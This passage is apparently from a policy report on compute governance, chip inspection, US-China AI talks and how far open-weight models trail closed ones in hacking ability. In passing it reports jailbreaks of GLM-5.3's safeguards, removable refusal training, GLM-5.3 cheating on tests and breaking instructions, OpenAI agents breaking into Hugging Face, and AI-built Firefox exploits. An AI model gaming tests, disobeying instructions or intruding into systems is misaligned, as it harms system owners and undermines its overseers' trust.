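| National project | The government or its contractors | The project | The government | The government |

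Only the allied partnership and the national project would take custody of future frontier models' weights from private developers. CFG's centre would hold only the weights of its own models. The first three proposals would also leave today's companies in place, and they depend on someone being able to check what the companies do.

### How inspection would work

An inspection begins with each country declaring its large AI sites, the chips in them and the work they do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into checking whether the declared work is what the owner claims and checking whether anyone is doing undeclared work, at a known site or a hidden one. Cheats will exploit the weakest check, so strict inspection of declared sites achieves little if nobody looks for secret ones.

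Counting chips needs no new technology. Inspectors can visit a site, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says this could start immediately if governments allowed it. It proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer may be able to spread one training run across many small sites.

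A chip could also report its own location. A trusted server sends it a coded question, which the chip answers using a secret key stored inside it. The signal cannot travel faster than light, so the time it takes sets a limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

An answer that arrives after 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres. The owner can delay the answer but not speed it up, so they cannot make a distant chip appear close. The weak point is the chip's key, because anyone who extracts it can put it in another device at the approved address and move the chip elsewhere.

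Finding out what a chip is doing is much harder. In one method, the owner keeps a log of every large job, and inspectors rerun a sample of those jobs on a separate cluster that both sides trust. They then compare the total computing in the log with how much the site could have done, judging by its power use. If the figures match, the site had no computing left over for a secret training run.

Small errors in inspection matter a great deal. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier calculation would perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. If inspectors could account for only 90% of the site's work, the remaining 10%, equivalent to 10,000 chips, could reach the same total in about ten months.

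Inspection would be easier if a site's hardware limited what it could be used for. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Such a site could still run models to answer users' questions, which takes little traffic outside each group, but its groups could not efficiently train a large model together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off their chips if inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing. As a precedent for constant supervision of private business, it cites American slaughterhouses, which may not operate without a government inspector present.

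| Task | What inspectors could use now | What researchers still have to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips | Site visits, cameras, sales records | Finding smuggled chips and hidden sites |
| Confirm location | Repeated visits | Protecting the secret key against a government's engineers |
| Identify the work | Readings of power, heat and network traffic, which give clues | Proving that a job matches its description when the owner is trying to cheat |
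| Test the right model | Protected areas on some Nvidia chips, which can run agreed code without revealing data | Making them secure against states, and finding reliable tests for dangerous skills |
| Question staff | Interviews, whistleblower schemes, intelligence work | Knowing how many violations these would miss |

Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of their methods needed years of development. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but expected states to be able to evade the devices until engineers had built working versions and tested them against attacks. Interviews and whistleblower schemes could begin much sooner, though an owner who needs only a few loyal staff may keep a secret from both.

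Even perfect inspection of large sites would miss most misuse. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that uses thousands of chips for months, because anything stricter would intrude on ordinary computing. A criminal group searching for software flaws with a stolen model could use far fewer chips.

### Why weights are not like uranium

The nuclear analogy fits AI chips quite well, although Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Belfield compares training a model to enriching uranium, because each is a long and expensive process that uses a scarce input and is hard to hide. The supply chain for chips is even more concentrated than the one for nuclear equipment. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, whereas each type of equipment that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59.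 Only about one in 400,000 chips is among the newest AI chips, so inspectors could ignore almost all ordinary electronics.

An inspector can test a sample of uranium to see how enriched it is, but a chip that has just been used to train a dangerous model looks no different from one used to recommend videos. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, so an agency would have to keep lowering its thresholds and monitoring more sites.

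The nuclear analogy fails for model weights. Nuclear inspectors compare the material that enters a plant with the material that leaves or remains, so stolen plutonium can show up as a shortfall. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file intact, so an inspector could account for every chip and see no sign of the theft.

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" have objected that software is intangible. Belfield replies that the finished model is intangible but its training is not, so governments should act before or during training. This is a good answer for models that nobody has trained yet, but it does not help once a model's weights have been published or stolen.

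Under Belfield's plan for sharing model weights, a licensed organisation could copy a frontier model's weights and retrain the copy to stop refusing requests, using far less computing than the original training run. Belfield compares sending weights to licensed organisations with shipping low-enriched uranium to power stations. But low-enriched uranium needs much more processing before it can be used in a bomb, while a frontier model's weights already contain the dangerous capabilities.

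Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in a very secure data centre and monitoring it closely. This is the nearest equivalent to guarding plutonium, but allies would then depend on whoever controlled the data centre, which under Belfield's plan would be the United States. In June 2026, the United States cut off allied users of Fable 5 overnight.

### Concentrated power and a single target

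Belfield accepts that the partnership would reduce frontier projects "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". That would make it much easier for whoever ran the project to misuse it, and would leave fewer competing ideas about how to build AI. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that every major technological revolution brings demands for central management in the name of safety, security or jobs.

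Belfield replies that power is already concentrated, and that a joint project would at least answer to several elected governments. Allies and companies would learn when a training run was due, so a single leader would find it harder to start one secretly. Those allies and companies could also leave the project. During the Manhattan Project, by contrast, American officials hid much of the spending from Congress and the vice-president.

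The right to leave gives partners limited leverage if the cluster, the guards and the weights all stay in America. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have some, since the project would need Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips, but Taiwan and other East Asian allies also rely on American military protection. Canada or Italy would have much less. Belfield describes a technology that could strengthen the allies' position by giving each partner a veto: chips that would start a frontier training run only after every partner had approved it with a digital signature. Engineers have yet to build this into leading chips, and Washington would have to agree to it.

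CFG's proposed centre would spread power better because no single government would run it. The governments involved might steer projects towards their own industries, so CFG would keep them out of decisions about individual programmes.

Inspection can concentrate power as well. A device that lets an agency switch off chips used to break the rules could also let it switch off a political opponent's chips. Baker and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve any such action.

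The other main objection is that a single project would give spies one very valuable target. Supporters answer that the present targets are badly defended. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that all the leading American laboratories "are almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning infiltrated by Chinese intelligence. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND, a research institute. Stopping a determined state takes the fourth or fifth level, and no company had reached the third in 2024.

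Whether one target is safer than four depends on how much better its defences are. Suppose four laboratories hold similar models, and a foreign agency has a 10% chance each year of stealing the weights from any one of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁴ = 34%

A single project would make theft less likely as long as the agency's chance of stealing from it stayed below 34%, which it probably would with government protection. But a successful theft might yield a more capable model than any of the four, and sending copies to licensed organisations in a dozen countries would again create many targets.

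High security would also drive away many researchers and slow the work of those who stayed. Belfield describes windowless rooms, bans on personal phones, intrusive questions about money and family, and restrictions on foreign travel. Secrecy can hide mistakes from people who might correct them. Belfield's example is the "missile gap", one of several Cold War scares that secrecy helped produce and that encouraged an arms race.

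### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Belfield would leave China out of the partnership because of the risk of espionage, and expects the inspection agency to start without China too. An agency made up of American allies would mostly inspect countries that already trust one another. It could not reassure Washington about Chinese training runs or Beijing about American ones, and that reassurance is the main reason to have inspectors.

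The United States and China have instead started with new talks on AI safety, which they agreed to at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who argued that such talks would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first dialogue took place by late September, while Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public.

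Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. According to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the two leaders had agreed on that name, though the Chinese text kept "AI".

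The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account included keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026).

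None of this gives either country the right to count the other's chips, test its models or see its safety reports. The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's systems, the US government could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack.

American officials could do that only if they knew about the incident. In July OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and California later decided that its law had not required a report. The channel would be much more useful if each country required its developers to report such incidents promptly to their own government, and neither country would need the other's consent to do so.

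Full inspection would require much more trust, and the burden would be uneven. American companies own far more AI chips than Chinese companies do, so most of the declared sites would be American, while Washington would worry most about undeclared Chinese sites. As a modest first step, each side could let the other's engineers try to defeat a monitoring device on a small test cluster that held no valuable models. The two sides could then find out whether the device worked before either government had to open a real data centre.

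## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of control through computing power

On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither Moonshot nor any government can now withdraw them. Restricting closed models, or inspecting the sites where they are trained, keeps a dangerous skill out of general use only while open-weight models lack it. In late 2026 open-weight models were about three months behind the best public closed models overall, and six to seven months behind in hacking.

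### How researchers measure the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open-weight model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had by then reached 368.

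This method leaves out models that developers keep private or offer only to partners, such as Mythos Preview. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag behind the best existing model is therefore probably longer than three months, but only the developers know how much longer.

Epoch AI measured hacking skill separately, with an index that combines cybersecurity benchmarks into one score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that the best open-weight model on this index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its score matched that of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI had found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months on general ability.

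Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and published the results in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that test as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

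| What the test covered | Date | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, one index | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| General ability, another index | May 2026 | The best since January | 4 months on average |
| Cybersecurity benchmarks combined | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Short hacking tasks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
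| A long attack on a simulated network | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

The choice of test matters a great deal, so the difference between the July and October figures does not show that the gap in hacking was widening. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found lags of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a test they have seen, which may explain the difference. Models can also cheat on tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks but also broke its instructions in separate tests. The longer estimates are probably more accurate for work that no developer has prepared a model for.

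### Whether an open-weight model has caught up with Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Kimi's weights appeared just under seven months later, on 4 November. That gap fits the lag of six to seven months that Epoch calculated, but Epoch based its calculation on GLM-5.3, not Kimi.

No published hacking test appears to cover both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos Preview. The closest evidence is for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. AISI and CAISI, the US government's testing body, tested it on the ExploitBench benchmark, where it scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the hardest level, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of 41 tasks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. TechInformed reports that the strongest closed models in the comparison, with their safeguards switched off, reached that level in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

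Kimi K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than Kimi K3, though by Moonshot's own account it remains behind the best closed models. Its general score is higher than Claude Fable 5's, the version of Mythos 5 with safeguards, but that comparison is misleading for hacking because Moonshot deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro in that area. Current evidence does not show that Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos Preview.

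GLM-5.3 is a better candidate and came out earlier. Z.ai announced it on 14 August, a little over four months after Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models with similar abilities "have now arrived" and that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was good at building complete exploits on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic sells a competing product and gains if buyers distrust GLM-5.3, but CAISI had also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

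Epoch's lag is consistent with Anthropic's claim but doesn't prove it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count the six to seven months back from October, to between mid-March and late April. Mythos Preview appeared in that period. But if GLM-5.3 scored only halfway between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Epoch measures the lag by looking back as Raschka does, Mythos Preview would still be the first closed model to score at least as high. The lag would then be the same as if GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview. A lag in months is therefore a poor measure of the remaining skill gap after a jump as large as the one in April.

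Uren (2026) argued in Lawfare on 26 June that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate about restricting Mythos moot. AISI's July results suggest that this claim was premature, since the best open-weight model then matched closed models from November and February. By the end of September, the claim was much easier to defend.

### The limit Moonshot set for itself

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and from its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. It kept the model's general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

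Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of finding and exploiting real flaws. A similar version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the share of failed tasks from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept five sixths of the uncut version's improvement over Kimi K3, probably because exploiting a flaw depends mostly on reading and writing code, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

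The cuts put Kimi K3.1 Pro just below another open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test. By this measure Moonshot kept its promise, because attackers could already download a better model. The availability of that model also limits what the cuts achieved. AISI warns that people with the weights can often easily undo refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Leaving out knowledge is probably more durable, because attackers would have to find suitable material and retrain Kimi on it, though they may be able to do so.

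Nothing indicates that the owners of Moonshot's chips took part in this decision. The US government had little influence either. Its voluntary framework explicitly rules out restricting open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. The Chinese government could have more influence. In mid-October it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. Moonshot must have begun removing data well before then, though it may have known the proposal was coming. If the final rules treat a general model with hacking skills as one of these tools, Chinese developers might need permission to publish weights, which would give the Chinese government a power over open-weight models that the US government lacks.

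### How a country short of chips stays close

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements that the site holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026). The estimates for Horinger imply about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a little over half of what Epoch assumed for Anthropic's machines at the end of 2025.

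AI compute is also unevenly distributed between countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese companies own only about half that share.

Yet 7% of Colossus 2 is enough to train a strong model. Take the estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, and assume that Horinger's chips reach 40% of their peak speed:

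5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (81,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 7.8 million seconds, or 90 days

Colossus 2 would need about six days at the same efficiency. Horinger would probably take longer than 90 days in practice, because Huawei's chips have worse software. Epoch AI calls the software for Chinese chips "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable" and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training while they can get them. There is no evidence that Moonshot used Horinger. The calculation shows only that a country can have far fewer chips than its competitor and still have enough for one large training run.

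Chinese developers also try to get more from each chip. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency, according to Fortune (2026). Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* reports that Kimi K3 converts computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as the previous Kimi. A developer with that advantage over a competitor could do with a fifth of the competitor's chips what the competitor does with half of them.

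Z.ai skipped the most expensive part of training for GLM-5.3. According to the company, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and got every gain from the later stages of training. If that is right, a developer can raise a model from well below Mythos Preview to near it in about two months, without the kind of new training run that chip inspectors would look for.

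The Decoder, a news site, reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3 and of having access to export-controlled Nvidia GB300 chips. The site thinks Kimi K3's weakness at exploits supports the distillation accusation. A model trained on a safeguarded model's answers might well learn its coding skill but little of its hacking skill. However, leaving hacking material out of ordinary training data would produce much the same pattern.

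Distillation from Fable is also unlikely to explain most of Kimi K3's ability, because Anthropic had sold Fable 5 for less than three weeks in total when Fortune covered Kimi K3 on 16 July. That may have been long enough to improve a nearly finished model. If the accusation is true, Anthropic's own public service helped to close the gap, and no control over Chinese data centres would have prevented that.

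### What scarce compute still limits

A shortage of chips matters more for the next generation of models. If the next frontier run takes ten times as many operations as Grok 4's, Horinger would need about two and a half years to finish it, and Colossus 2 about two months. Developers also need machines for experiments. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's research and training were already using more than ten times Horinger's capacity.

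Huawei can't fill this gap soon. It lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing speed for each gigabyte of memory will grow over the same period, from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives the gap in total computing power produced:

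2026: 73 × 3 ≈ 220 times

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100 times

China's access to foreign chips therefore matters more than Huawei's progress for the next few years. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million Nvidia H200s in a single year would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. American export policy could lengthen or shorten the lag much faster than Chinese factories can. However, experience with GLM-5.3 suggests that even strict controls would mainly affect large new training runs.

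Chips also limit how many copies of a finished model can run at once. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill 3,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least 38 H100s, which would cost about $1.3 million at their launch price. A criminal group could rent them for much less, and a provider would see nothing unusual in a customer renting 38 chips.

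A single attack costs even less. AISI estimated that a long attempt on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the comparable Claude models. A thousand attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $46,000. Few criminals could afford to search all important open-source software every week, but one good flaw in a popular program is enough for them. The owner of a site with 14 times Horinger's capacity could search roughly 14 times as much code in the same time. That advantage helps security only if somebody uses the machines to look for flaws and somebody else repairs the flaws.

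### Saxe's case for wide access

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and computer security, thinks governments and developers should stop trying to keep hacking skills scarce. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that attackers already have strong open-weight models, which they can retrain to be more useful for crime than closed ones. Attackers are also unlikely to rely on closed models, because the developers' security teams would watch and block them. He concludes that restrictions on closed models mainly burden defenders. Saxe would let the public use the best closed models, with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response.

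Defenders also have advantages, which Saxe thinks restrictions waste. They outnumber attackers, have far more GPUs, and can check their software before they release it. A skilled team can already break into almost any organisation with traditional methods, so AI may add more to defence than to attack. As evidence, Saxe points out that criminals have for several years had AI tools for deceiving people, but these have not transformed their business.

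This argument is persuasive for monitored access for ordinary security staff, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved in that direction. It is weaker for a model several months ahead of every alternative. A criminal who avoids closed models today because open ones are nearly as good might take more risks for a much better tool, and stolen accounts and jailbreaks reduce those risks.

Saxe also wants American developers to publish stronger open weights. The argument is that if most companies in democracies ran Chinese models, software under Beijing's indirect influence would send commands to their servers, and that this danger outweighs the help American weights would give attackers. Some American companies already rely on Kimi, including the coding company Cursor and the delivery company DoorDash, according to Fortune. But an American model can replace a Chinese one without being better at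 hacking. Amazon's open-weight Ergo, released on 1 December, was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure. If American developers followed Moonshot's rule of not exceeding the open-weight models already available, they could offer an alternative that gave attackers little new help.

### The case for a head start

Supporters can defend restriction even if it is temporary. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with closed models can act before others get the same abilities without safeguards. Fasano and colleagues make this case for Project Glasswing, whose members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model. Even four months can help a company that, like Mozilla, has enough staff to fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

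However, finding a flaw does not protect users until they receive the fix, and even a finished fix can arrive too late. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 was given security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but had not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. A user could have lost files and saved passwords just by opening the attacker's web page.

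This makes the head start shorter than the lag. The head start ends when an open-weight model can exploit a flaw, so defenders have to find the flaw, write the repair and deliver it before then. Mozilla could reduce the danger by publishing its fixes and its updates closer together. A hospital with an old scanner may have to wait for a supplier for a repair, and another two months of restriction would help little if the supplier never acts.

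The experiment also supports part of Saxe's case. Small projects need strong tools to write and test repairs quickly, and a short partner list leaves most of them out. A developer could reasonably restrict a new model's ability to build exploits for a few months while giving maintainers broad access to its help with repairs. That would use the head start better than either a closed list or an immediate public launch.

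### What evidence would decide between them

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, tried to test the fears against events. Earlier in the autumn, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, because little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. People online then gave the name "Black October" to a rush of critical flaws in widely used software, including the code-hosting system GitLab. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions. At the end of October, Lambert still largely held the earlier view, but was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

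This evidence is inconclusive. A rise in published flaws can mean that defenders are finding more of them, which was Glasswing's purpose. A quiet month after GLM-5.3 is consistent with both Saxe's belief that the danger is exaggerated and the belief that a head start let defenders fix the worst flaws in time. Investigators would have to establish which model an attacker used, whether a patch already existed, and whether the victim had been able to install it. If most damage came from old flaws with available patches, faster patching would matter more than restricting models. Frequent attacks through new flaws, soon after an open-weight model became able to find them, would strengthen the case for restriction.

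Anthropic could make a more direct test possible, because it has dated records of the flaws that Mythos Preview found from the spring onwards. Researchers could give GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro the unpatched versions of the programs, without hints and with a fixed budget, and count how many flaws each model found and could exploit. They could also check how many users had installed the patches by the day each model's weights came out. The head start would have helped a good deal if the open-weight models could exploit many of the flaws and most users had already installed the patches, but little if the models could exploit almost none or most users were still exposed.
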